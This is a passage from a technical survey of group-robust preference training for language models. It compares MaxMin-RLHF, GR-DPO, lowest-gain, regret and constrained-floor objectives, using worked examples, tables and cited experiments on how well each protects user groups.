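The two methods also differ in whether the model receives the user's group as input. MaxMin-RLHF trains a single model without this information, so when two groups have opposite tastes, answers that suit one better will suit the other worse. GR-DPO includes the group in the prompt, so its model can answer each group differently, and trade-offs between groups arise only because they share parameters and training effort. The table shows the effect in the opening example, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

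| Training method | Group in the prompt? | Majority's average reward | Minority's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices | No | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Inverse-size weights | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled choices | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GR-DPO | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |

MaxMin-RLHF returns the reference model here because any move towards one group's preferences lowers the other group's reward. When the prompt includes the group label, pooled training does as well as GR-DPO. Ramesh and colleagues prove more generally that, for labelled prompts, the worst-group objective has the same solution as the ordinary one, which is each group's own best model. GR-DPO can therefore improve on pooled training with labels only when data, model capacity or training time is limited.

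MaxMin-RLHF also has difficulty determining which group has the lowest reward, because rewards have no natural zero. If 1 were added to all the majority's rewards in the opening example, the minority's average would always be lower, and MaxMin-RLHF would train for the minority alone. The model would write short answers 88% of the time, and the majority's reward would fall from 0.50 to 0.12 on the original scale. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) removes the ambiguity by assuming that every reward has the same average under some known model. GR-DPO avoids it by comparing losses, which start at the same value for every group.

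### GR-DPO on synthetic groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on two artificial groups, with eight possible answers per prompt and 300 preference pairs, and repeated each test 20 times. They recorded the higher of the two groups' validation losses and the higher of their "reward errors", the true reward a group loses when the model's top answer differs from the group's.

The experiments covered three kinds of imbalance between groups. When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80% of the pairs), GR-DPO and GR-IPO did somewhat better than inverse-size weights. When the groups were the same size but the two responses in one group's pairs were harder to tell apart, inverse-size weights had no effect, and GR-DPO and GR-IPO beat plain DPO and IPO on both measures. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, GR-DPO and GR-IPO clearly beat inverse-size weights.

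In these main tests, the two groups agreed on the reward for every answer. The paper's formulas list the answers' features in a different order for each group, but they also swap the reward coefficients, so the two changes cancel. The difficulty was that one set of parameters had to work with both orderings. These tests are good evidence that GR-DPO helps when groups compete for parameters, but the groups never preferred different answers.

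An additional test in the appendix does involve such a conflict. Both groups have the same features but swapped coefficients, so they want different answers and the model can't tell them apart. GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error when difficulty differed. With both equal and unequal group sizes, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which is the measure closer to what users receive. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

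### GR-IPO on opinion surveys

The experiment with real opinions used the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B and survey questions answered in Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country and listed the options, and the model answered with a single letter. The country's most popular option was the chosen answer, and a random other option was the rejected one. Plain IPO used the same labelled prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the group weights and their tuning.

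Across five random seeds, GR-IPO had lower loss and higher reward accuracy than plain IPO for the worst-off country. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best-off and worst-off countries. The algorithm raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, which already lagged before preference training, and lowered those of the other three.

If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, and China, which had the least, didn't lag. Weighting groups by inverse size would have cut Japan's share of the influence from 28% to 20% and Egypt's from 22% to 20%. The survey data would then be a real example of size correction moving weight away from the groups that need it.

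The size of the benefit is uncertain. The test set held only a tenth of each country's items, about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. The training schedule also differed between the methods. It lowered the learning rate for GR-IPO when the worst country's validation loss stopped improving, but used the average loss for IPO, so some of GR-IPO's advantage may come from the schedule.

The paper's text also doesn't report whether the three countries that lost weight ended up better or worse than under plain IPO. A narrower gap doesn't show which happened, because a gap can also narrow when the best-off group does worse. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses it for fairness rules in general. Conversely, in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), DPO training for particular groups improved the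 match with every group's survey answers but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

Worst-group scores can hide changes too, because the worst-off group may be a different one after training. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, describes a test on toxic text in several languages where performance on Amharic improved. The worst-group score didn't show the improvement because another language now had the lowest score.

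### MaxMin-RLHF's results

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried their method on the film-review task described earlier, with an 80/20 split of users. A small model, GPT-2, learned to write reviews that were both positive and concise. The two tastes are compatible, so the result shows that worst-group training can satisfy both groups when that is possible.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and the simulated users described earlier. The table gives win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging on each group's behalf.

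| Group's taste | Single reward, even split of users | Single reward, best of four splits | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-level answers | 56.0% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| PhD-level answers | 52.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Concise answers | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.5% |
| Very informative answers | 54.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Friendly answers | 55.9% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Unfriendly answers | 52.6% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

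All six groups did better than with the starting model. The groups that were the majority in the skewed datasets (elementary, concise and friendly) did 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points worse than in their best single-reward run, while the minority groups did 2 to 8 points better than in theirs. If these differences are real, the majority groups' loss was small.

However, this evaluation again uses only 50 prompts, so no single win rate is reliable. All six comparisons share those prompts, so they aren't independent evidence either. Oddly, one model's answers scored well with both the simulated users who wanted friendliness and those who wanted the opposite, probably because the training improved qualities that GPT-4 rates highly whichever user it is simulating.

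Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the even split. MaxMin-RLHF does better in all six rows, by 0.8 to 8 points. These results don't show how well it works when the minority supplies little of the data.

### When the worst-off group has little data

Giving a small group's choices more weight doesn't add information about what the group prefers. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the groups close to parity. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's choices, so the error bound on the reward shrinks only with the square root of the number of those choices. For a group with 1% of the choices, the bound is about ten times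 as wide as it would be with the whole dataset.

Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's choices and then estimates only how each group weighs them. Policy training still targets the worst-off group. They tested the method on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority mostly wanted solutions that use guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the mathematics.

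| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics problems, it did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority's share was 15% or 20%, perhaps because shared features restrict what the model can learn about a group that has enough data of its own. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

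Mukherjee and colleagues also bound how much extra data a developer needs to identify the worst-off group. Their proof assumes that this is the group whose own best model spreads its probability most evenly over answers, which isn't true in general. For example, if a group gives every answer a reward of 1, its best model spreads probability as evenly as possible, yet the group is better off than one whose rewards are 0 and 0.5. The bound is therefore doubtful, but training may still target the wrong group if the reward estimates are poor.

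Sagawa and colleagues added C/√N_g to each group's loss, where N_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is an adjustable constant. This gives more weight in training to small groups, whose results are likely to be worse on new data. In the bird task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high improved results for the smaller groups but worsened them for the larger ones.

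Developers can also change whose choices they collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) allocates a limited budget of human feedback across types of user, based on how much each allocation would improve a measure of welfare across those types. Unlike giving a neglected group more weight, collecting more feedback from it gives the model more evidence about that group.

### Between the average and the worst group

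Ramesh and colleagues name two limits of their method. It offers little over ordinary training when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and concentrating on the worst-off group may lower average performance. For developers who want a compromise, they propose minimising

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g L_g + χ · max over g of L_g.

Here the μ_g are fixed weights and χ runs from 0 (an ordinary weighted average) to 1 (GR-DPO). Each group's effective weight is (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g. In the worked example, with μ_g = 0.5 for both groups and χ = 0.5, the updated weights would be 0.44 and 0.56 instead of 0.38 and 0.62. No group's weight can fall below (1 − χ)μ_g, so a group with persistently noisy choices couldn't end up with all the weight. The paper leaves open how to choose χ.

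Xiong and Singh offer a different scale between the two extremes. They combine average rewards r_1, …, r_m, one for each objective or group, into

(Σ α_i r_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 the combined score is a weighted average of the groups' rewards, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest reward. With equal weights, the rewards of 0.71 and 0.53 from pooled training in the three-answer example give a combined score of 0.62 at p = 1, about 0.57 at p = −10 and 0.53 in the limit. The algorithm solves the problem as a series of weighted-average problems, which are easier to train for, and this works because worst-group training is closely related to weighted training. *MPO* (2025), which introduces a way of combining separately trained models, derives the MaxMin-RLHF objective by taking a weighted sum of rewards and choosing the least favourable weights.

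All these methods shift weight between groups but treat each group's data as fixed. *TPO* (2026) criticises this in GR-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF because a group's questions or tastes may change after the data are collected. If the preference data from one country are mostly about politics, a low loss for that country is weak evidence that the model will suit people there who ask about their health.

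## When a group objective guarantees that no group loses

Giving more weight to the worst-off group can help it at another group's expense. Whether a training objective protects every group depends on what it measures for each one. Suppose a developer can keep the reference model or replace it with one of three fine-tuned models, X, Y and Z. Group A supplies 80% of the data and group B supplies the rest. For now, assume that the two groups' rewards have the same zero point and scale.

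| Model | A's reward | B's reward | 80/20 average | Lowest reward | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.28 | +0.15 | −0.02 |
| X | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Y | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

A developer who maximises the 80/20 average chooses Z, and B loses 0.02. Maximising the lowest reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF, leads to X, and A loses 0.25. Maximising the lowest gain leads to Y, the only model that leaves both groups better off.

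### Why the lowest gain can't be negative

Write G_g(π) for group g's gain under model π. The lowest-gain objective is

max over π of min over g of G_g(π).

Fine-tuning starts from the reference model, so the reference model is itself a permitted choice, and every group's gain under it is zero. The model that maximizes the lowest group gain must therefore have a lowest gain of at least zero, which means no group loses. The proof doesn't depend on the groups' sizes or on how much their preferences conflict.

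Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, used this argument for decisions under uncertainty, with possible states of the world in place of groups. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, proved a similar no-harm theorem for groups that share one predictor, provided the baseline is one of the permitted predictors.

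By the same reasoning, the lowest-reward objective guarantees only that no group ends up below the lowest starting reward. In the table that level is 0.30, so group A could lose as much as 0.50. A worst-group objective protects every group if all groups start at the same value of whatever it measures, which is true of gains, since they all start at zero, but usually not of rewards.

The KL penalty doesn't break the guarantee. With the penalty, the developer maximises

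min over g of G_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Both terms are zero at the reference model, so the best value is at least zero. Every group's gain at the optimum is therefore at least β times the KL divergence, and if the model changes, every group strictly gains. Xiong and Singh write the MaxMin-RLHF objective in the same form but with rewards in place of gains. A developer could convert rewards into gains by subtracting each group's average reward under the reference model, which they can estimate from sampled answers.

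Sometimes the safest choice is to keep the existing model. In the opening example, where one group wants detail and the other brevity, lowest-gain training with a KL penalty leaves the model unchanged, as MaxMin-RLHF did.

For groups that ask the same questions, it is possible to work out exactly when everyone can gain. Let r̃_g be group g's reward for an answer minus its average reward for that prompt under the reference model. Swapping the order of the maximum and minimum, which the minimax theorem allows here, gives the best value of the penalised objective as

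min over λ of β · E_x log E_ref[ exp( Σ λ_g r̃_g / β ) ],

where the weights λ_g are non-negative and sum to one. This is positive unless some choice of weights makes Σ λ_g r̃_g zero for every answer the reference model can write. In other words, every group can gain unless some weighted average of their rewards scores all the answers to each prompt equally.

In the earlier three-answer example, each group had its own favourite and both gave the third answer 0.8. No weighting of the groups gives all three answers the same average score, so both groups can gain. Lowest-gain training raises each group's expected score from 0.60 to 0.62 when β is 1, and to 0.77 when β is 0.1. Under pooled training, however, lowering β made the smaller group worse off.

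If one group likes all answers equally, its gain is always zero, and the penalised objective returns the reference model even if all the other groups agree on an improvement. For more than two groups, Han and colleagues use a leximin rule, which maximises the lowest group's result, then breaks ties by the second-lowest, and so on. This rule would let the other groups improve if it were applied to unpenalised gains. Han and colleagues leave open how to compute it efficiently for many groups.

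A mixture can also guarantee a larger gain than any single option. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first scenario and 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Choosing each action half the time guarantees an improvement of 0.5. Language models already vary their answers, so they can use such mixtures. In the option table, behaving like Y 57% of the time and like Z 43% of the time would give both groups a gain of 0.08.

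### GR-DPO and the log 2 ceiling

GR-DPO uses losses instead of rewards, and every group starts with the same loss under the reference model, log 2 or about 0.693. Since the optimizer can choose the reference model itself, no group's training loss exceeds 0.693 at the exact optimum. Pooled DPO guarantees this limit only for the average loss.

Suppose two groups compare the same pair of answers. The first group supplies 80% of the choices and always picks the first answer, while the second group always picks the second. If the model can't tell the groups apart, pooled DPO gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the first group and −log 0.2 = 1.61 for the second. Worst-group training leaves both losses at 0.693, because any change that lowers one raises the other. The average loss is therefore also 0.693, compared with 0.50 under pooled DPO.

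Ramesh and colleagues put the group label in the prompt, which removes the conflict. The model can then favour the first answer for one group and the second for the other, so both losses can fall towards zero.

A lower loss doesn't ensure better answers. If the model could write only the two answers in a pair, a loss below log 2 would mean that it now writes the group's preferred answer more often. But real prompts have many other possible answers. Suppose the reference model writes the chosen answer 40% of the time, the rejected one 40%, and a third answer, which appears in no recorded pair, 20%. After training, these become 10%, 1% and 89%. The chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so with β at 1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095. But if the group's rewards for the three answers are 1, 0.5 and 0, its average reward drops from 0.60 to about 0.1.

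*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that this can happen because the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, even if the chosen answer's probability also falls. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the freed probability can go to other answers, particularly those that were already likely before DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this tendency and describes the theory as still incomplete.

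Even an exact solution can leave the rejected answer on top. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the optimal model ranks the chosen answer higher only if

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β.

With β at 0.1 and a reward lead of 0.5, the fine-tuned model still favours the rejected answer if the reference model makes that answer more than about 148 times as likely as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure of alignment. It is much less serious when judged by gains, because the odds have still moved in the group's favour.

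### Noisy groups can dominate

GR-DPO can give most of the weight to a group whose members often disagree, even when that group's loss can't fall any further. The lowest possible loss is 0.688 for a group split 55/45, barely under the log 2 ceiling, and 0.199 for a group split 95/5.

Suppose two groups of equal size both prefer the first of two answers, one by 55 to 45 and the other by 95 to 5. They share a model that can't distinguish between them. The reference model produces each answer half the time, and β is 1. The table includes a target based on regret, which here means a group's loss minus the lowest loss that group could have.

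| Training target | First answer written | Loss of the 55/45 group | Loss of the 95/5 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Lowest average loss | 75% | 0.782 | 0.343 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 55% | 0.688 | 0.608 |
| Lowest worst-group regret | 77% | 0.809 | 0.319 |

Worst-group training stops when the model writes the first answer 55% of the time, because going further would raise the noisy group's loss, which is already the higher one. This leaves the consistent group with three times its minimum loss. Yet both groups prefer the first answer, so a model that wrote it 77% of the time would give both a higher average reward. The noisy group's loss would rise at 77% only because the model would predict that group's choices too confidently.

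Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, warn that worst-group training can turn into training for the group with the largest unavoidable loss. They propose minimising the highest regret across groups instead. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses the same measure, which it calls excess loss, for groups whose records contain different tests. For every group, an excess loss of zero means that no permitted model could do better for that group.

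However, subtracting the unavoidable loss removes the log 2 ceiling. All groups start at the same loss but have different minimums, so they start with different regrets. In the table, the noisy group's loss ends above log 2 (0.693).

### Gain and regret

The same problem arises when a group's regret is defined as its own best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. Suppose the reference model gives A a reward of 0.95, which is A's best, and gives B 0.20, when B's best is 0.90. A new model gives A 0.75 and B 0.70. Both regrets are now 0.20. The highest regret has fallen from 0.70 to 0.20, so the new model is much fairer by this measure, even though A's reward has dropped by 0.20.

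Minimising the highest regret guarantees only that no group's regret ends above the highest starting regret, which is 0.70 here. The lowest-gain objective would let B improve only through changes that do not make A worse off.

Han and colleagues found such a loss in real data, though without a language model. They predicted the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age and measured the results separately for white and non-white workers. Compared with predicting the average, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the highest regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, for whom the results were worse than predicting the average. The shortfalls of 18% and 174% were nearly equal in absolute terms, because the possible improvement was about ten times larger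 for non-white workers.

Equal absolute gains would have the opposite fault here. White workers would get nearly all of their possible improvement and non-white workers only about a tenth of theirs. Han and colleagues instead maximise the lowest relative improvement:

(gain over the baseline) / (largest possible gain over the baseline).

Both groups then get 57% of their potential improvement. Relative improvement is zero for every group at the baseline, so the no-harm guarantee holds. Unequal potential was common in the data. The two groups' potential improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor.

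The argument for regret is that a baseline may not deserve protection. Mo and colleagues object that methods that measure from a baseline pull the solution towards it, so they work well only if the baseline is reasonable. A regret objective counts a group's poor start as a shortfall to repair, possibly at the expense of groups that started well. Choosing between gain and regret therefore partly means deciding whether to protect existing advantages.

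Targeting worst-case regret can also be less pessimistic than targeting worst-case reward when the reward model is uncertain. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models against the worst plausible errors in a single reward model. On a separate, more trusted reward model, the peak score was 1.43 for worst-case regret, 0.79 for worst-case reward and 1.20 for ordinary PPO. The worst case ranged over reward errors, so the result doesn't show how either target affects different groups of users.

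### Rewards without a common zero or scale

The option table gave both groups' rewards on one scale, but rewards estimated from pairwise choices have no natural zero. The choice of zero doesn't affect anyone's preferences, but it can change which model has the highest minimum reward across the groups. With the figures in the table, that model is X, but it would be Y if all of group A's rewards were 0.5 lower, and Z if they were 0.7 lower.

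Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that the unknown constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A minimum welfare level therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point for the welfare scale. A minimum gain over the reference model is unaffected because the constant cancels. Their own method constrains training with a minimum welfare level.

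Measuring gains in reward removes the unknown zero point, but the scale is still unknown. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and annotators' reliability together, and in its model, doubling all the rewards and halving everyone's reliability leaves every choice probability unchanged. Brodkey and colleagues point out that even perfectly consistent choices don't show how strong a preference is.

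The no-loss guarantee still holds if a group's rewards are on the wrong scale, because multiplying gains by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss. But the scale affects how the groups share the benefit. In the mixture of Y and Z, both groups gained 0.08. If the developer's estimates halved B's rewards, B would seem to gain less, and the mixture that maximizes the lowest gain would contain more of Y. A would then gain 0.05 and B 0.11 in the original units. Relative improvement avoids this problem because each group's scale cancels. With mixtures of the same four models, each group would get 39% of its possible gain under either scale.

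Extra data can help establish a common scale for comparing groups. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) infers the strength of a preference from how quickly a person chooses, assuming that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. That assumption could fail for a group reading in its second language. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of whether a single answer exceeds each of two fixed quality levels, and proves that these judgements determine both the average reward and its spread. Comparing groups this way requires them to interpret the two levels the same way.

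### Training stops short of the optimum

The no-loss guarantee applies to the exact optimum of the true gains. Suppose the estimate of each group's gain is off by at most ε for any model, and training stops within δ of the best estimated value. The lowest estimated gain is then at least −δ and the lowest true gain is at least −(δ + ε), so a group can lose up to δ + ε. This matters most when groups are nearly opposed, because the optimum then offers almost no gain to offset the error.

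Han and colleagues prove a related bound for relative improvement. The shortfall from the best possible result shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and the group with the fewest examples usually determines the bound. The bound is also looser when any group has little room to improve, because a small error is then a large fraction of what that group could gain. The proof doesn't cover models with far more parameters than data, and they leave that case as an open problem.

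A small error can raise a group's loss more at a compromise between groups than at that group's own optimum. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two groups whose ideal predictions are 1 apart. The worst-group solution is halfway between them, and missing it by 0.1 raises the worst group's squared error by 0.11. The same miss would add only 0.01 for a model trained for one group alone, because the loss is flat around that group's optimum and sloped at the midpoint.

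A developer can guard against estimation error by requiring a gain under every plausible set of rewards. Petrik and colleagues show that the result depends on how the models are compared. Suppose a group's reward under the reference model could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, and a new model's reward is 0.05 higher wherever the true value lies. The usual test rejects the new model because its lowest plausible reward, 0.45, is below the reference model's highest, 0.60. The reference model would fail the same test against itself. Comparing both models under the same assumed rewards shows the 0.05 gain.

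This caution limits how much a policy changes. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers policies that choose whether to treat each kind of case. It proves that the rule with the best worst-case improvement keeps the baseline decision wherever the evidence allows either a gain or a loss from changing it. Small groups have the least evidence, so in a shared model their uncertainty could limit improvements for everyone.

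### When one training step helps every group

Training reaches its final model through many small steps, and it is possible to check whether a single step helps all groups. The gradient ∇L_g is the direction in which a change in the model's parameters raises group g's loss fastest. A small step d changes that loss by about ∇L_g · d, so every group's loss falls if

∇L_g · d < 0 for all g.

Such a step exists unless some weighted average of the groups' gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is zero. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a model Pareto critical when no such step exists. With two groups, this happens only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

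Pooled training can raise one group's loss even when another step would lower every group's loss. Suppose two groups' gradients have length 1 and partly conflict, with a dot product of −0.6. For a small step of size η along the pooled gradient with 80/20 weights, the larger group's loss falls by 0.68η and the smaller group's rises by 0.28η. With equal weights, both losses fall by 0.20η. The smaller group's loss falls only if the larger group has less than 62.5% of the weight.

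At each step, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. As *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, this average either gives a direction that improves every objective or is zero, in which case the model is Pareto critical. If the steps are small enough and the gradients accurate, no group's loss ever rises above its starting value. In the opposed pair, the gradients point in opposite directions from the start, so this algorithm would leave both losses at 0.693.

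Chen, Li and colleagues use a gentler correction. Their method starts from a weighted average of the gradients, shifts it towards the objective that would improve least, and caps each objective's extra weight at the weight the user assigned to it. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks. However, their convergence theorem shows that training converges to a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as ordinary weighted training does. The method can reduce conflict during training, but on the opposed pair with 80/20 weights it would still end at losses of 0.22 and 1.61, which leaves the group with the smaller weight unprotected.

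*Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that strictly avoiding conflict between objectives, such as those of different groups, can stall training at a model that is worse than another for every objective. It therefore allows steps that temporarily hurt one objective if most others gain substantially. Training can stall this way because a Pareto critical model need not be Pareto optimal. Even when no small step improves every objective, there may be a better model further away. A developer who allows temporary losses can still protect every group by comparing the final model with the reference model and keeping the reference if any group has lost.

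## Setting a minimum outcome for each group

Training for the lowest gain treats all groups alike. A developer may instead want to train for the main population while guaranteeing a smaller group some minimum result, or floor. Latham and Moharrami write this as ordinary preference training with a constraint:

maximise E_π[r₁] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E_π[r₂] ≥ J.

Here r₁ is the main population's reward, r₂ is the protected group's reward, and J is the floor. The coefficient η, written β in earlier formulas, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

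### Weights that respond to the outcome

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a weight. It adds λ · (E_π[r₂] − J) to the objective, with λ at least zero. Since λJ is the same for every model, any fixed λ gives an ordinary training problem with the combined reward r₁ + λr₂. The solution has the usual form:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + λ r₂(x, y)) / η) / Z_λ(x).

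So λ is the protected group's weight when the main population's weight is 1. To find it, the algorithm minimises

g(λ) = η · E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − λJ,

whose slope is the protected group's average reward minus the floor. In practice, this means trying a value of λ, measuring the group's reward, and raising λ if the result is below the floor or lowering it if the result is above. The search works because a higher λ never lowers the group's reward. If the group meets the floor without any extra weight, λ stays at zero.

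In the three-answer example, each group has a favourite answer that is worthless to the other group, and both groups value answer c at 0.8. Both groups start at 0.600. The table shows the results with η set to 1.

| Floor for group 2 | λ | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.757 | 0.468 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.673 | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.601 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 2.39 | 0.515 | 0.800 |

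Without a floor, training for group 1 lowers group 2's reward by more than a fifth. A floor at group 2's starting level prevents this loss, and group 1 still gains 0.073. A search for the λ that meets this floor might try λ = 1 (where group 2's reward is 0.643), then 0.5 (0.560), then 0.75 (0.603), and continue until it settles near 0.73.

A developer could get the same model with fixed weights of 58% and 42% and the KL coefficient lowered to 0.58, but would have to know those numbers in advance, and they depend on what the groups like. If c were worth only 0.5 to each group, both would start at 0.50, and a λ of 0.73 would leave group 2 at 0.455. Keeping group 2 at 0.50 would take a λ of 1, which leaves the reference model unchanged. Group weights can therefore protect a group if training adjusts them until the group's result reaches the floor. λ stops rising once the group reaches its floor,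 whereas the weights in GR-DPO can keep rising for a group with noisy choices.

A floor for one group doesn't protect the other, so protecting everyone requires a floor for every group, including the majority. In the example, any floor for group 2 above about 0.70 pushes group 1 below its own starting level. At 0.80, group 1 falls to 0.515, even though a model that always wrote c would give both groups 0.80. That model is so far from the reference that the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

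### Absolute and relative floors

The floor of 0.60 is both an absolute level and a relative requirement that group 2 does no worse than under the reference model. The two kinds of floor differ when groups start at different levels. An absolute floor of 0.60 would let a group that starts at 0.80 lose 0.20, and it would require a group that starts at 0.30 to gain 0.30, which may be impossible. A relative floor of zero gain would protect both groups from loss but could leave the second at 0.30 indefinitely. An absolute floor suits a standard that everyone is owed, such as a minimum quality of medical answers in every language, while a relative floor is better for ensuring that training makes no group worse off.

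Latham and Moharrami prove their guarantees for absolute floors, which need a reward scale with a fixed zero. In their language-model experiment, they derived the floor, J, from the data as the reference model's estimated score plus 70% of the difference between that score and the best available one.

The experiment used about 74,000 training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is safer and which is more helpful. The method maximised safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. The estimated safety score rose from −1.900 to −1.603, and the helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647. On about 7,000 test examples, helpfulness was above the floor. However, the trained policy only chose between two stored answers to each prompt, and the reward models used to train it also scored the results. The scores also measured safety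 and helpfulness rather than outcomes for different groups of users. The experiment is evidence that the search for λ works, but it doesn't test whether people in a protected group would prefer the resulting answers.

### Several floors at once

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) allows any number of floors and gives each its own multiplier. Each multiplier rises while its result is below the floor and falls, as far as zero, while the result is above it. The paper's floors apply to qualities such as safety, but the mathematics is the same if each floor applies to a group.

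Floors that are attainable separately may be impossible to meet together. In the three-answer example, a model could give group 1 0.90 or group 2 0.70, but no model can do both. Group 1 gets 0.90 if the model writes group 1's favourite half the time and c the other half, which leaves group 2 with 0.40. With floors like these, the multipliers would grow without limit. Both sets of guarantees therefore assume that some single model exceeds every floor by a margin. The reference model always meets floors of zero gain, but when groups' preferences conflict directly, there may be no model that exceeds all of those floors.

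If the floors can't all be met, a developer can lower some of them, keep the reference model, or train a model that misses them by as little as possible. Xiong and Singh treat the acceptable combinations of rewards as a target region and train the model to minimise the distance between its rewards and that region. For floors of 0.90 and 0.70, ignoring the KL penalty, the closest model writes group 1's favourite 15% of the time and c otherwise. Group 1 gets 0.83 and group 2 gets 0.68. How the groups share the shortfall depends on the units of reward. If group 1's rewards were recorded on a scale twice as large, the closest model would give the groups 0.84 and 0.64 in the original units.

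Even when a solution exists, training can circle around it. Solving exactly for each value of λ is impractical with a large neural network, so developers usually alternate small updates to the model with small updates to the multipliers. A multiplier keeps rising until the group reaches its floor. By then it may be too high, so the model overshoots and the multiplier later falls too far. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which every round of updates moves further from the solution. Standard guarantees for such methods cover the average over all rounds, but developers release the last model. Li and colleagues therefore predict the next update to both the model and the multipliers, and use the prediction to correct the current one. They prove that the last model then converges to the solution if it can represent any distribution over answers, and to a point near the solution if it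 is a neural network.

These methods don't always need a separate reward model for the protected group. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains one model with ordinary DPO for the main objective, then uses it to train a second that balances this objective against the constraint. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also works directly from pairwise choices and sets lower bounds on secondary objectives. It reports higher rewards than competing methods for 1.3-billion-parameter models.

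### Certifying a floor from limited data

A model can meet a floor in estimated reward and miss it in true reward. Latham and Moharrami guard against this by raising the floor:

1. Estimate the protected group's reward from its choices, and calculate an error bound ε that holds for every answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
2. Replace the floor J with J + ε.
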